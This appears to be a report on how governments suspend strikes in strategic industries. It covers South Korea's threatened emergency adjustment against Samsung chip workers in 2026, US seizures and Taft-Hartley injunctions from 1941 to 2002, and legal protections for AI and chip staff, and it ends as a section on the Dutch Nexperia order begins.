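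The union wanted Samsung to commit 15 percent of the chip division's operating profit to bonuses every year and to abolish the cap on them. Samsung proposed 10 percent and wanted to keep more discretion over payouts. The chip division made 53.7 trillion won (about $36 billion) in the first quarter of 2026, or 94 percent of the company's profit, according to Asia Business Daily (2026). The gap between 10 and 15 percent was worth about 2.7 trillion won, or $1.8 billion, for that quarter.

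The two sides also disagreed about who should share the money. The chip division makes memory, manufactures chips for other companies and designs chips, but only the memory business was profitable. The union wanted to divide the bonuses equally among the three businesses. Samsung called the amounts sought for the loss-making ones excessive.

The strike was to run from 21 May to 7 June. AsiaNews' *The South Korean government intervenes as Samsung workers are poised to strike* (2026) reported that about 48,000 people were expected to take part. It cited estimates that the strike would cut the world's supply of DRAM, the working memory in computers and servers, by 3 to 4 percent, and of NAND storage chips by 2 to 3 percent. These cuts are small, but buyers were already competing for a limited supply of chips.

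### How emergency adjustment works

Articles 76 to 80 of the Trade Union and Labor Relations Adjustment Act (published in English by the Korea Legislation Research Institute) set out the power to suspend a strike. The strike must endanger the national economy or people's daily lives, and it must either concern a public service or be large or special in nature. The act's list of public services includes transport, water, energy, hospitals, banking and telecommunications, but not chipmaking, so the minister would have had to rely on the size or nature of the Samsung strike.

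The labour minister makes the decision. He must first hear the opinion of the chair of the National Labor Relations Commission, the public body that mediates labour disputes, but he does not have to follow it. He does not need a court order, unlike an American president seeking an 80-day halt to a strike. Once he announces his decision and the reasons for it, the strikers must stop immediately and may not resume for 30 days.

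The commission starts mediating at once, through a panel with one member each for the workers, the employer and the public. Its chair has 15 days to decide whether to send the dispute to arbitration. Either side can also demand arbitration on its own, whereas in an ordinary dispute both must request it unless an existing agreement between them says otherwise. An employer can therefore insist on a binding award while its workers are unable to strike, though a union that expects a favorable award can also demand one.

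The arbitrators' award has the same force as a collective agreement. A party can challenge it for breaking the law or exceeding the arbitrators' authority, but not for being a bad deal, and the award normally stays in force during the challenge. Anyone who continues industrial action during the 30 days risks up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won (about $13,000).

If the minister had announced an emergency adjustment on 21 May, the chair would have had until 5 June to decide on arbitration. The ban on striking would have lasted until 20 June, almost two weeks after the planned strike was due to end.

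The ban covers all industrial action, which leaves workers unsure what they may still do. According to Newspim's *삼성전자 파업 갈등 격화* (2026), a Korean news agency report, a slowdown or a coordinated day of annual leave could count as an illegal strike if it disrupts normal work. Bargaining, petitions and complaints to regulators remain legal, and the act still forbids employers from punishing workers for lawful union activity. Uncertainty about leave days could still discourage workers from these legal activities.

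### The four earlier uses

South Korean governments have used the power to suspend strikes four times since its introduction in 1963. *파업 시 긴급조정권 발동하나* (2026), in the Seoul daily Kyunghyang Shinmun, describes how each dispute ended.

| Date | Strike | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Korea Shipbuilding and Engineering | The two sides negotiated a settlement |
| 1993 | Hyundai Motor, after about 40 days | Tentative agreement one day later |
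| August 2005 | Asiana Airlines pilots, after 25 days | Mediation failed and the commission imposed terms |
| December 2005 | Korean Air pilots, after three days | Arbitration settled the dispute |

Some Asiana union officers continued the action, and courts convicted them of obstructing business. The two airline strikes also led the government to class air transport as an essential public service. Workers in these services must keep a minimum level of operations running during any strike, and employers may replace up to half of the strikers. Samsung cannot, because the act bars other employers from using outsiders to do strikers' work. If a future government classed chipmaking as an essential public service, every later strike at Samsung would be weaker, even without an emergency.

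The 1969 and 1993 cases are the best precedents for acting against Samsung, because both involved manufacturers that provided no public service. But both are old, and the 1969 case dates from the authoritarian rule of Park Chung-hee.

### Loss estimates from nothing to 100 trillion won

On 14 May Kim Jung-kwan, the industry minister, wrote on social media that emergency adjustment would be unavoidable if the strike went ahead. He called Samsung's chip business virtually the country's only "core strategic asset". His remark had no legal effect, because the law gives the decision to the labour minister.

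Kim Young-hoon, the labour minister, was a train driver before he led the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions (KCTU), one of the country's two big union federations, from 2010 to 2012. That same day he posted that he had found negotiating harder than striking, and urged both sides to keep talking, but his ministry was reviewing whether the strike met the legal test.

Prime Minister Kim Min-seok ended the public disagreement on 17 May, when he said in a televised address that the government would have to consider every measure, including emergency adjustment, if the strike threatened massive damage to the economy. He called the next day's talks effectively the last chance to avoid the strike.

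The prime minister said the strike could cost up to 100 trillion won ($66 billion). The industry minister had given the same figure, but only for the case in which every wafer in production was ruined. A wafer takes more than five months to process, so a factory always holds many unfinished ones. The industry minister estimated lost production at up to 1 trillion won a day, or up to 18 trillion won over the whole strike.

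Other estimates were much lower. Ahn Ki-hyun, head of the Korea Semiconductor Industry Association, said that recovering from even a minimal stoppage would take at least a week and that restarting could cost several hundred billion won. Tom Hsu, an analyst at the market research firm TrendForce, expected memory production to continue almost normally because the factories are highly automated. *Foreign media rush to report Samsung Electronics strike delay* (Financial News, 2026) reports that he thought the strike would mainly affect Samsung's other chips.

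Nobody can check these estimates because the strike never happened. The 100 trillion won figure is the least credible as a forecast because it was based on the assumption that nobody would look after the wafers, which Samsung had already asked a court to prevent.

### Whether a chip strike met the legal test

Supporters of intervention pointed mostly to Samsung's size. Its 2025 sales equaled about 13 percent of South Korea's GDP, and more than 90 percent were exports, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Weighs 'Emergency Mediation'*. When the government stopped the Asiana strike, it cited losses of 323 billion won over 25 days. Samsung's average daily sales in 2025 were about 914 billion won. Jo Jun-mo, an economist at Sungkyunkwan University, said the dispute went beyond wages because it affected the stability of core industries and supply chains.

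The comparison with Asiana exaggerates the difference, because delayed sales are not always lost. Samsung also held inventories worth 52.6 trillion won at the end of 2025, but that total covered the whole company, and buyers were taking memory as fast as Samsung could make it.

Critics relied on the lawyer Song Young-seop's legal analysis of a 2016 strike at Hyundai. He argued that a company's size is not enough to justify suspending a strike, and that the strike must affect the public interest in a way comparable to a stoppage at a utility. On this view, the government would have to show direct and immediate harm to the public, such as the cancelled flights in 2005. That seems stricter than the law, which treats harm to the national economy as a separate ground from harm to daily life.

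A better objection is that the government would probably have had to wait a few days before suspending the strike, as it did with Korean Air. The English translation requires only that harm be "likely", but the Korean text requires the danger to exist already. That would have been hard to prove on the first morning of a strike at an automated factory, with staff still protecting the wafers.

Both union federations objected to the threat. The Federation of Korean Trade Unions (FKTU) said that using a last-resort power merely because a strike would be expensive would set a precedent against workers at every large company. The KCTU warned that the state could then intervene in lawful strikes across all "national strategic industries", as Seoul Shinmun's *“긴급조정권 안 된다” 양대 노총 반박 성명* (2026) reports. The International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, has repeatedly recommended that South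 Korea abolish the power, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Hints at Invoking 'Last Resort' Emergency Mediation Authority*.

A KCTU official told Newspim that the threat to suspend the strike lets management do nothing, because it can expect the government to step in. The government replied that it had to protect the economy, and one of its officials added that unstable memory supply could damage the country's competitiveness in AI. These concerns may justify ending a long strike, but they do not address how the threat affects bargaining before a strike begins.

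### The court order and the last day of talks

On 18 May the Suwon District Court partly granted a request that Samsung had filed in April against two of its unions. It ordered the unions to keep facilities and processes directly linked to safety running at normal levels during a strike, to provide enough staff to prevent damage to equipment and materials, and not to occupy key facilities, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026).

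This was the only legal restriction imposed on the strike. It left most workers free to walk out but kept them from ruining unfinished wafers, which the government had used as the basis for its largest loss estimate. It also weakened the case for an emergency adjustment, since the court had already reduced the danger.

Court orders may restrict Korean strikes more often than the minister does. In November 2026 about 500 workers held a partial strike at Samsung Biologics, a drug manufacturer in the same business group. A court had restricted strikes in nine categories of work there, so the union called mainly support staff out on strike, and the company reported no disruption to production, according to UA.News' *Samsung Biologics union to vote on joining FKTU*.

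On the morning of 20 May, Samsung Electronics and its union failed to reach an agreement. The union said it had accepted the government mediators' proposal and that Samsung had refused it. At about 4 p.m. the labour minister took over the mediation himself, and at about 10:30 p.m. the union announced a tentative deal.

### What the union got

Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung strike averted as labor, management reach tentative deal* gives the main terms.

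| | Union's demand | Samsung's position | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus pool | 15% of operating profit | 10% | 10.5% of an agreed measure of performance |
| Limit per person | None | Keep the existing limit | None |
| Division among chip staff | Equal, whether or not a unit makes a profit | Less for loss-making units | 40% for the whole division, 60% for profitable units, from 2027 |

Samsung will pay the new bonus in its own shares for at least ten years. To qualify, the chip division must earn more than 200 trillion won a year from 2026 to 2028 and 100 trillion won a year from 2029 to 2035, according to Human Resources Online's *Samsung Electronics union calls off planned 18-day strike* (2026). The same article expected payouts of up to 600 million won (about $400,000) for a chip worker in 2026. Samsung also agreed to raise wages by an average of 6.2 percent and keep its existing profit-sharing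 scheme, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Samsung, SK Hynix Reportedly Reaches Tentative Wage Deal With Union*. JURIST reported a bonus pool of 11.5 to 12 percent, a figure that possibly includes both the new bonus and the existing scheme.

Members approved the deal on 27 May with 46,142 votes, or 73.7 percent, in favour, according to *삼성전자, 이달에만 제6·제7노조 연이어 설립 추진* (류, 2026).

### Whether the threat weakened the union

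Fear of the government may have led the union to settle. The deal came three days after the prime minister's speech and hours before the strike, and the Wall Street Journal cited government pressure as one reason for it. The union moved 4.5 percentage points from its opening demand on the size of the pool, while Samsung moved half a point.

A KCTU official told Kyunghyang Shinmun that the prospect of a suspension would put pressure on Samsung as well as the union. If the minister had stopped the strike, arbitrators might have imposed something close to the mediators' proposal, which the union said it had accepted and Samsung had rejected. Samsung may therefore have had more to lose from arbitration over pay, while the union would have lost the right to strike. The union's leader, Choi Seung-ho, refused to disclose the proposal, so nobody outside the talks can tell whether the final deal was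 better or worse for his members than the proposal.

The opposite reading is that the importance of the chips won the workers better terms. They got the cap abolished, and a cabinet minister spent an evening negotiating the pay of a single company's staff, which JURIST calls highly unusual. According to AsiaNews, the two sides had provisionally agreed to abolish the cap before the last day's talks, so that concession did not depend on the minister's final intervention. However, the government had been threatening to act for days.

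SK Hynix is a useful comparison because it sells the same scarce product. Its workers won an uncapped 10 percent in 2025, before the dispute at Samsung. In August 2026 management wanted to pay 60 percent of the bonus in shares rather than cash, and production workers rejected this by 25 votes (Nam, *SK hynix unions reject wage deal over stock-based bonuses*, 2026). Three weeks later they accepted an even split between cash and shares, with 57 percent in favour, and the talks ended without a strike (The Korea Times, *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash*, 2026). Based on the August forecast of annual profit, the expected bonus was about 700 million won per employee (Nam, *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages*, 2026).

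SK Hynix's workers won similar sums without any reported threat of emergency adjustment. The simplest explanation for the payouts at both companies is that memory was scarce and very profitable, so a long stoppage would have cost either employer too much. Strategic status probably had less effect on the size of the payouts than on how Samsung's workers could use their bargaining power. It brought the government into the talks and meant that an 18-day strike could have been halted on its first day.

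The workers could accept that risk more easily in 2026 because Samsung had record profits to share. In a downturn they would have less to bargain with, and they might get no bonus if the division missed its profit targets. The minister could still argue that Samsung was too important to the economy to allow a strike.

### Divisions inside Samsung after the deal

The deal divided the workers. By early June about 18,000 people had left the largest union, which had lost its majority status, according to Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026). Many of those who left worked in the division that makes phones and appliances, where the deal could pay staff as little as a hundredth of what a chip worker received. Two rival unions each passed 20,000 members. A court case in Suwon threatened to void the deal, but the bonus was still in place in November.

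On 5 November one of those rivals, Donghaeng, rallied outside Samsung's headquarters to demand an apology and immediate cash compensation for device staff. The memory shortage had enriched Samsung's chip division but hurt its device division. Webtekno's *Samsung’da Prim Gerginliği* reports that the device division lost 800 billion won in the third quarter, partly because of the rising cost of memory.

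Two more unions filed for registration that month, which would bring the total to seven. Lee Won-il, who founded the seventh, was one of two officers the largest union had expelled while reorganising around chip workers. The FKTU had accused Samsung of trying to divide the union by insisting on different bonuses for different units. No evidence has emerged that this was the company's aim, but a workforce with seven unions will find it harder to agree on another strike.

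The largest union has also tried to influence Samsung's investments. On 29 June the company announced plans to spend 400 trillion won on two chip factories in Gwangju, in the south-west, as part of a government project. The union said 84 percent of the 8,300 members it surveyed opposed the plan, mostly because of concerns about transfers and working conditions, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung union seeks say in Honam chip investment plan*. A labour law reform that took effect in March lets unions bargain over business decisions that affect working conditions, and in some cases strike over them.

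The union intends to bring up the factories in next year's negotiations. If it went on strike over them, the government would be deciding whether to suspend a strike against its own project. A minister could truthfully say that the factories mattered to the economy, but would also have a political interest in the outcome.

### Whether strategic technology laws restrict staff

South Korea's laws on strategic technology can restrict how chip workers use their knowledge and where they take it, but they do not ban those workers from striking. A 2022 act on high-tech strategic industries, which covers semiconductors, lets companies that hold designated technologies name key specialists, with their consent, and sign contracts that limit the specialists' moves to competitors abroad. Leaking such technology for use abroad can bring a long prison sentence.

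The labour act bans strikes by workers at designated defence companies who mainly make military goods, or who supply power and water for that work, and violators face up to five years in prison. The ban would not apply to Samsung's ordinary memory business unless the government classed the company as a defence producer and its chips as military goods. That would be much harsher than emergency adjustment, because the ban has no time limit.

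Chip workers may also face longer hours, because the government's planned law on special industrial zones would exempt research staff from the 52-hour working week. In August the National Samsung Electronics Union asked the government to drop the exemption, and asked whether workers were "consumables" (최, 2026, *전삼노, '메가특구법'에 "노동자가 소모품인가"…주52시간 예외 철회 촉구*).

An older law on industrial technology is the most likely to discourage whistleblowing. Since 2020 it has barred people who lawfully receive information containing protected technology from using or disclosing it for any purpose other than the one they received it for. Campaigners for chip workers with cancer and other illnesses objected because they rely on factory records to find out which chemicals workers were exposed to. A worker who obtained such a record for a compensation claim could break the law by giving it to a journalist.

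## Strikes in American war industries, 1941 to 1952, and what the law still allows

South Korea's labour minister can halt a strike by announcing his decision, but an American president has to ask a judge to halt one. The difference goes back to 1941 to 1952, when Presidents Franklin Roosevelt and Harry Truman sent soldiers into an aircraft plant and took over dozens of factories and mines, until Truman lost a Supreme Court case over the country's steel mills.

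### The aircraft plant near Los Angeles, June 1941

In June 1941 the United States was arming quickly but was not yet at war. North American Aviation was building the P-51 Mustang fighter, the B-25 bomber and a training aircraft at a plant near Los Angeles, according to L.A. Daily Mirror's *North American Aviation Strike* (2011). The United Auto Workers (UAW) had won the right to represent the workers by only 70 votes. The union wanted to raise the lowest wage from 50 to 75 cents an hour. A federal board was still mediating when the workers walked out on 5 June.

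Four days later, in *Executive Order 8773* (1941), Roosevelt ordered the War Department to take over the plant and run it. He relied on the "unlimited national emergency" he had proclaimed two weeks earlier and on his constitutional powers as president and commander-in-chief. A 1940 law let him seize a plant whose owner refused military orders, but this owner had not refused any. No court ruled on the seizure. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2025), the company did not fight it, and the UAW's national leaders supported the Army.

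Troops with fixed bayonets cleared the picket lines. The officer in charge telegraphed "Strike broken wide open," according to *Army Takes Over Plant*, a newspaper report from that week. The soldiers could not force anyone to build aircraft, and the threat of conscription probably did much to get strikers back to work. The Pittsburgh Press' *Aviation plant strikers may lose draft deferment* (1941) reported that three local draft boards were moving against almost 100 strikers, whose jobs had kept them out of the Army.

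The best account of what followed is a weak source, an anonymous online post titled *FDR forced to send in military during 1941 North American Aviation strike*. According to the post, 111 workers were reclassified, production returned to normal on 12 June, and a new contract followed on 1 July. The contract date fits the official record, since Roosevelt ordered the plant's return on 2 July. If the post is right, the contract gave the workers the raises they had demanded, even though they had lost the strike.

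### The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943

In June 1943, after repeated coal strikes, Congress gave Roosevelt explicit power to seize struck plants. He had vetoed the act, partly because it also restricted unions in ways he disliked, but Congress overrode him. The president could take over any factory, mine or other facility useful to the war once he found that a labour disturbance had interrupted its work and would unduly impede the war effort. Truman made those findings about an Oregon plywood maker in 1945, in *Executive Order 9593*, published by the Truman Library.

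The act made it a crime to encourage or fund a strike at a seized plant, with up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $5,000. It expressly exempted workers who only stopped working. At war plants the government had not seized, a union had to give 30 days' notice, and the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that runs union elections, then held a secret strike ballot.

Managers of seized plants mostly kept their jobs. In a 1944 order, Roosevelt told the Navy to let them keep running the plants as far as possible, and to apply the terms set by the War Labor Board, the wartime tribunal for labour disputes. A seizure therefore imposed the board's terms on whichever side had rejected them.

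Workers did not always gain from government takeovers. The Army ran Cleveland Graphite Bronze for about two months in 1944, and the union claimed victory. But the takeover defused the grievance behind the strike, and federal conciliators later decided it in the company's favour, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Cleveland Graphite Bronze Seizure*. In Philadelphia in August 1944, white transit workers went on strike to keep eight Black colleagues from training as streetcar drivers. The Army took over the lines and ended the strike within a week.

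Workers could also lose legal protection for strikes when the government took over from private owners. The Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 bars federal courts from stopping most strikes by injunction. Truman seized the soft-coal mines in May 1946, and the miners struck that November in defiance of a court order. In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the Supreme Court held that the 1932 act did not protect them while the government was their employer, and it upheld large fines against the union and its president, John L. Lewis.

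The number of strikes rose after the 1943 act, from about 3,750 that year to nearly 5,000 in 1944, but most were short, so the working days lost fell by about a third. The power to seize struck plants lapsed after the war. When Congress rewrote labour law in the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, it considered seizure again but chose a temporary injunction instead.

### Oak Ridge, where secrecy came first

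The Army built Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in secret to produce uranium for the atomic bomb. During the war it persuaded national union leaders to put off organising the people who ran the plants, partly because a public hearing before the NLRB might have revealed what the plants did. Workers there could not choose a union until 1946.

In the first elections, nearly 40 percent of the 12,000 eligible workers voted against any union, according to Time's *Labor*. In the run-offs, Time reported, the American Federation of Labor (AFL) won the research laboratory and its rival, the Congress of Industrial Organizations, won a uranium plant by 25 votes out of 3,811, while most workers at the largest plant, Y-12, wanted no union. Y-12 did not have one until February 1951, according to the plant's own short history (2014).

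Security concerns also limited workers' choice of union. In 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb programme, told General Electric to stop recognising the United Electrical Workers at its atomic laboratory in New York State. Officials suspected the union's leaders of communist ties.

The 1948 strike threat at Oak Ridge began when Carbide and Carbon Chemicals took over the laboratory and wanted the same pay and conditions there as at its two neighbouring plants. About 900 maintenance, operating and service workers would have lost their better terms, and they voted to strike from midnight on 5 March. Truman responded with the first use of Taft-Hartley's emergency procedure, which is still law. The dates come from his report to Congress, published by the Truman Library (1948).

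| Step | What the act provides | Oak Ridge, 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Board of inquiry | The president appoints a board if he believes a strike or lockout would imperil the national health or safety. It reports the facts and may not recommend terms. | Appointed 5 March, reported 15 March |
| Injunction | The attorney general may ask a federal court to forbid the strike or lockout. | Granted 19 March |
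| Bargaining | Both sides must keep trying to settle, with federal mediators, but neither has to accept a proposal. | No agreement |
| Second report | After 60 days the board reports each side's position and the employer's last offer. | 18 May |
| Ballot | Within 15 days the NLRB asks employees, in secret, whether they accept that offer. It then has five days to certify the result. | Rejected on 1 and 2 June, by 771 votes to 26 |
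| End | The attorney general must ask the court to lift the injunction. Workers may then strike, and the president reports to Congress. | Lifted 11 June |

The two sides settled on 15 June without a work stoppage, four days after a strike became legal again. Workers received raises of 6.5 to 40.5 cents an hour, backdated to December, and sick leave based on length of service. The board had found the two sides' positions unchanged after 60 days, which suggests that the injunction stalled bargaining and that the renewed threat of a strike helped to end the dispute.

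The order bound the company too, so Carbide could not cut pay or worsen conditions in the meantime. The union's supporters still thought it unjust. *Taft-Hartley Injunction Hits AFL Union* (1948), an article in a labour newspaper, criticised the government for stopping workers from striking when they had offered to submit the dispute to arbitration.

Truman acknowledged that the laboratory did research and did not directly produce weapons or their fuel, but the board found that an interruption would gravely endanger national safety. Truman set up a commission on labour relations at atomic sites, which led in 1949 to a standing panel to mediate disputes there. Strikes continued, and in 1954 President Eisenhower wrote of a renewed strike threat at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge and in Paducah, Kentucky, and turned to the courts again.

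### The labour title of the Defense Production Act

When the Korean War began, Congress included a title on labour disputes in the *Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950). It let the president call voluntary conferences between management and labour and carry out what they agreed, but barred any action inconsistent with Taft-Hartley. Later summaries tend to exaggerate these powers. Blakemore, writing for the History Channel's website, lists a power to "force settlement of some labor disputes" among the parts of the Act that Congress later dropped.

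A separate title gave the government more leverage by letting it control wages and prices. A union and an employer who agreed on a large raise might need approval from the Wage Stabilization Board. The board could also recommend terms in disputes that threatened defence production.

Congress ended the board's role in disputes, effective July 1952. The labour title expired on 30 April 1953, according to the U.S. Code's *Settlement of Labor Disputes* (1994). The act now has no procedure for strikes, so a president could not use it to bring a pay dispute at an AI company before a federal board.

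### Why Truman lost the steel mills

Steel was the Wage Stabilization Board's biggest case. The steelworkers' contracts expired at the end of 1951, and the union put off a strike for 99 days while the board considered its claims. The union accepted the board's proposals, but the companies refused to unless the government allowed a larger price increase than it was offering.

Truman could have begun the Taft-Hartley procedure, but the workers had already waited longer than its 80 days. On 8 April 1952, hours before the strike, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over the mills, citing the emergency and his constitutional powers. The companies' managers kept running the mills, and the workers stayed at work.

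The Defense Production Act still allowed the president to requisition property if he found that the need was immediate and that he had exhausted every other way of getting it on fair terms, and if he paid compensation. Government lawyers told the courts that this process was too cumbersome for the crisis.

On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black reasoned that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No act authorised this seizure, and Congress had declined to authorise such seizures in 1947. Black found no authority in the Constitution either. The president's power as commander in chief did not extend to taking private property at home to stop a labour dispute, and a president who decided on his own who should run an industry was making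 law, which is the job of Congress.

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result, and courts now rely mostly on his opinion. He thought a president's power depended on what Congress had done:

- With the express or implied approval of Congress, the president is at his strongest. Anyone who challenges him has to show that the federal government as a whole lacks the power.
- Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the outcome may depend on events more than on legal theory.
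- Against the will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb". He can rely only on constitutional powers that Congress may not take away.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had passed laws for seizing plants and handling strikes, and Truman had followed none of them.

As attorney general in 1941, Jackson had defended the seizure of North American Aviation and compared the strike there to an insurrection, and the dissenting justices used this against him. He answered that the company had binding government contracts, that the strike had broken the union's agreement, and that national labour leaders had approved the takeover. He added that a judge should not treat an advocate's public statements as law, even when the judge had been that advocate. These distinctions are real, but the 1941 seizure would have been hard to defend if the company had sued after 1952.

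The seizure had kept steel in production for eight weeks but had not brought a settlement, and the steelworkers walked out on the day of the ruling. About 560,000 people were on strike for 53 days, until 24 July. During the strike Congress formally asked Truman to use Taft-Hartley, and he declined. The union got roughly the terms it had proposed four months earlier.

### If a president seized a data centre or a laboratory

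Suppose technicians at an American-owned data centre go on strike, and the president orders the Pentagon to take it over because the military's AI systems run there. On Jackson's reasoning, he would be acting against the will of Congress, which provided for injunctions against such strikes in 1947 and let the president's powers to seize struck plants and requisition property expire.

The government could reply that Congress has never considered a strike at a data centre, so the case belongs in the zone of twilight. It could cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court treated Jackson's groups as points on a spectrum and accepted that long tolerance by Congress can support a president. This reply seems weak, because Congress's rules on how presidents may deal with strikes apply whatever the struck plant makes. A war might make judges more cautious, but the Supreme Court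 ruled against Truman during the Korean War.

A seizure would be easier to defend if the company itself had refused an order. Section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act, which allows compulsory orders for the armed forces, also lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses or fails to fill one. Its wording about articles and materials fits an order for chips much better than an order for access to a frontier model. It is less clear whether a company "fails" to fill an order when its workers strike. The Communications Act of 1934 also lets a president take control of wire communication facilities in a war or under threat of one. That might cover a data centre that carries network traffic, but it is less likely to cover a cluster used only to train models.

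The government would have to pay for what it took. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court made the government cover losses that a seized mine had suffered because of a wage increase ordered during the seizure. Many AI developers spend far more than they earn, so a long seizure of one could lead to an expensive dispute over which losses the government must cover.

Seizing a laboratory would also gain the government less than seizing a steel mill. The government could hold the building and the model weights, but the researchers could resign, as they could if it ordered their company to retrain a model. Those who stayed might lose the right to strike, because the government could cite the 1947 coal ruling to argue that a federal court can forbid strikes at a seized company. Striking is a crime for federal employees, but it is uncertain whether the staff of a seized company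 would count as federal employees under that law.

### How often the 80-day injunction has worked

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Emergency Disputes* (1969) covers the 29 times presidents used the Taft-Hartley procedure through 1968. More than half of these disputes were on the docks, in aircraft and aerospace, or in atomic energy. The government asked for an injunction in 25 cases and obtained one each time. Only the coal miners, in 1950, kept striking in defiance of an injunction.

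Twenty-three of the disputes involved both an injunction and a strike at some stage. Thirteen of these ended while the injunction was in force, three ended afterward without a new stoppage, and seven ended only after workers went on strike once the injunction expired. Six of those seven were on the Atlantic and Gulf docks.

The ballot has done almost nothing to settle disputes. The NLRB held 15 votes on employers' final offers during injunctions. Workers rejected 12, and the other three produced no official result. They probably saw little reason to undercut their negotiators days before regaining the right to strike.

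Presidents have rarely used the procedure since. George W. Bush was the last to do so, in 2002, after employers had locked out West Coast dockworkers and 29 ports had closed. In October 2024 manufacturers and retailers urged Joe Biden to use it against a strike by 45,000 dockworkers, and he refused, according to Euronews' *إضراب عمال الموانئ الأمريكية* (2024).

### Whether a walkout at a chip plant or AI company would qualify

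The government has to show that the stoppage affects an entire industry or a substantial part of one, and that it would imperil the national health or safety. The first requirement has proved easy to meet. In 1952 a federal court in Buffalo halted a strike by about 1,600 people at one American Locomotive plant in Dunkirk, New York, because the plant made equipment that the atomic weapons programme urgently needed. In *Creating a Board of Inquiry to Report on a Labor Dispute*, Truman (1948) found that a strike at the Oak Ridge laboratory would affect a substantial part of an industry. There are so few AI developers and advanced chip plants that a strike at almost any of them could meet that standard.

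Proving the danger is harder. Labor History in 2:00's *Eisenhower Wields Taft-Hartley Against USWA* relates that when half a million steelworkers struck in 1959, Eisenhower argued that the strike threatened the country's economic health. The Supreme Court upheld the injunction on a narrower ground, the shortage of special steels for missiles and other defence projects, and left open whether damage to the economy would be enough. The South Korean law lists the national economy as a separate ground, so an argument like the one made against Samsung's workers would be weaker in an American court.

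Judges sometimes refuse to order strikers back to work. In 1971 a federal court in Chicago denied an injunction against a local strike at grain elevators. In 1978 another judge declined to renew a temporary order that coal miners had ignored, because he was not convinced that an emergency existed.

The government would be most likely to win a case over a long strike at Micron, the only large American maker of AI memory. Its lawyers could compare Micron's chips with the nuclear equipment from Dunkirk and show that the other suppliers were sold out. The case would be weak if the strike lasted only a week or two, because the Pentagon would still get its chips through a priority order.

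A walkout by AI researchers would be less dangerous at first, because finished models would keep running. Oak Ridge is the government's best precedent, because the court there stopped a strike at a research laboratory that made no weapons. The government might be helped by the NSA's finding that a company's newest model was a covered frontier model, which it could use as evidence that the model was important to national security, but not that a pause in research was dangerous. The government's case would be stronger if the walkout included the people who fix security flaws or guard the model weights.

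The act's definition of a strike includes any concerted stoppage, so a walkout by workers without a union could qualify. But the procedure is designed for workers and employers who are bargaining. Most American AI developers and chip plants have no union, and a ballot on the employer's last offer makes little sense if there has been no offer.

Section 502 of the Taft-Hartley Act also bars courts from using an injunction to make an individual work without consent, and one employee quitting is not a strike. A researcher with offers from rival companies could realistically resign. But if 50 people resigned on the same day and offered to return on better terms, a judge might well call that a strike.

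### Which AI staff the law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 covers most private employees, including highly paid professionals. A machine-learning researcher, a data-centre technician and a chip-plant operator all qualify, whatever their citizenship and whether or not they have a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled that the Act protected seven non-union workers who had walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop. Immigration rules generally do not treat joining a strike as a breach of a work visa, but a visa holder who loses their job has little time to find another sponsor.

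The act excludes supervisors, meaning anyone who uses independent judgement to hire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other staff. The NLRB decided in 2006 that a person can count as a supervisor if these duties take up as little as 10 to 15 percent of their working time. A research lead who writes code most of the week but decides who does what could therefore fall outside the act. Managers who make company policy are also excluded, which might include the head of a safety team who decides whether a model is fit for release. So are independent contractors, and many of the people who label data or rate model answers work as contractors.

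If staff at an AI company object to a military project, their legal protection depends as much on what they do as on their job titles. The protection for acting together over working conditions mostly does not cover someone who refuses a task alone.

| What they do | Protection under the 1935 act |
|---|---|
| A group stops all work over the project's long hours | Yes, but the company may hire permanent replacements |
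| A group stops all work because it opposes how the military will use the model | Doubtful, unless it can tie the protest to its own working conditions |
| A group refuses the project but continues its other work | Usually none, because the NLRB treats this as a partial strike |
| One engineer refuses the project for reasons of conscience | Usually none, unless she is relying on a right in a union contract |
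| A supervisor joins a walkout | None |

Refusing to work on a single project is probably the most natural protest for an engineer who likes the rest of the job, but it has some of the weakest legal protection. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government, and some of them complained to the NLRB. Disrupting an office raises other issues, but like engineers who refuse a project, they faced the question of whether an objection to a customer concerns working conditions.

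Section 502 also provides that employees who stop work in good faith because of abnormally dangerous conditions are not on strike. That would help operators who leave a chip plant during a toxic gas leak, provided they have objective evidence of the danger. The danger must be at their own workplace, so the section would be hard to apply to researchers who fear what a model might do to people elsewhere.

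Workers at different companies have even less room to act together. Taft-Hartley bars unions from striking or picketing at one company to make it stop dealing with another. For example, a union of data-centre technicians could not lawfully stop work to make their employer drop a chip supplier whose own workers were on strike. CounterPunch's *Solidarity Strikes and Taft-Hartley’s Long Shadow* (2026), an opinion piece in favour of legalising such strikes, argues that the ban makes it easier for an employer to isolate one group of workers and move their work elsewhere. A few chip suppliers and data-centre operators serve most of the large AI developers, so a solidarity strike, if it were legal, could be very powerful, and it would also give the government a much better case for an 80-day injunction.

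## Nexperia and Europe's emergency powers over chips

In July 1952 the Netherlands passed a law that lets a minister restrict what companies do with their property when supplies are at risk. No minister used it until 30 September 2025, when Vincent Karremans, the economic affairs minister, applied it to Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen.

Nexperia makes diodes, transistors and other simple parts that control electric current in cars, phones and household appliances, and it ships more than 110 billion a year. These are not AI chips, but the case matters for AI because a minister used a Cold War supply law on a chipmaker in peacetime, without declaring an emergency, and the law is not limited to simple chips.

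### The order of 30 September 2025

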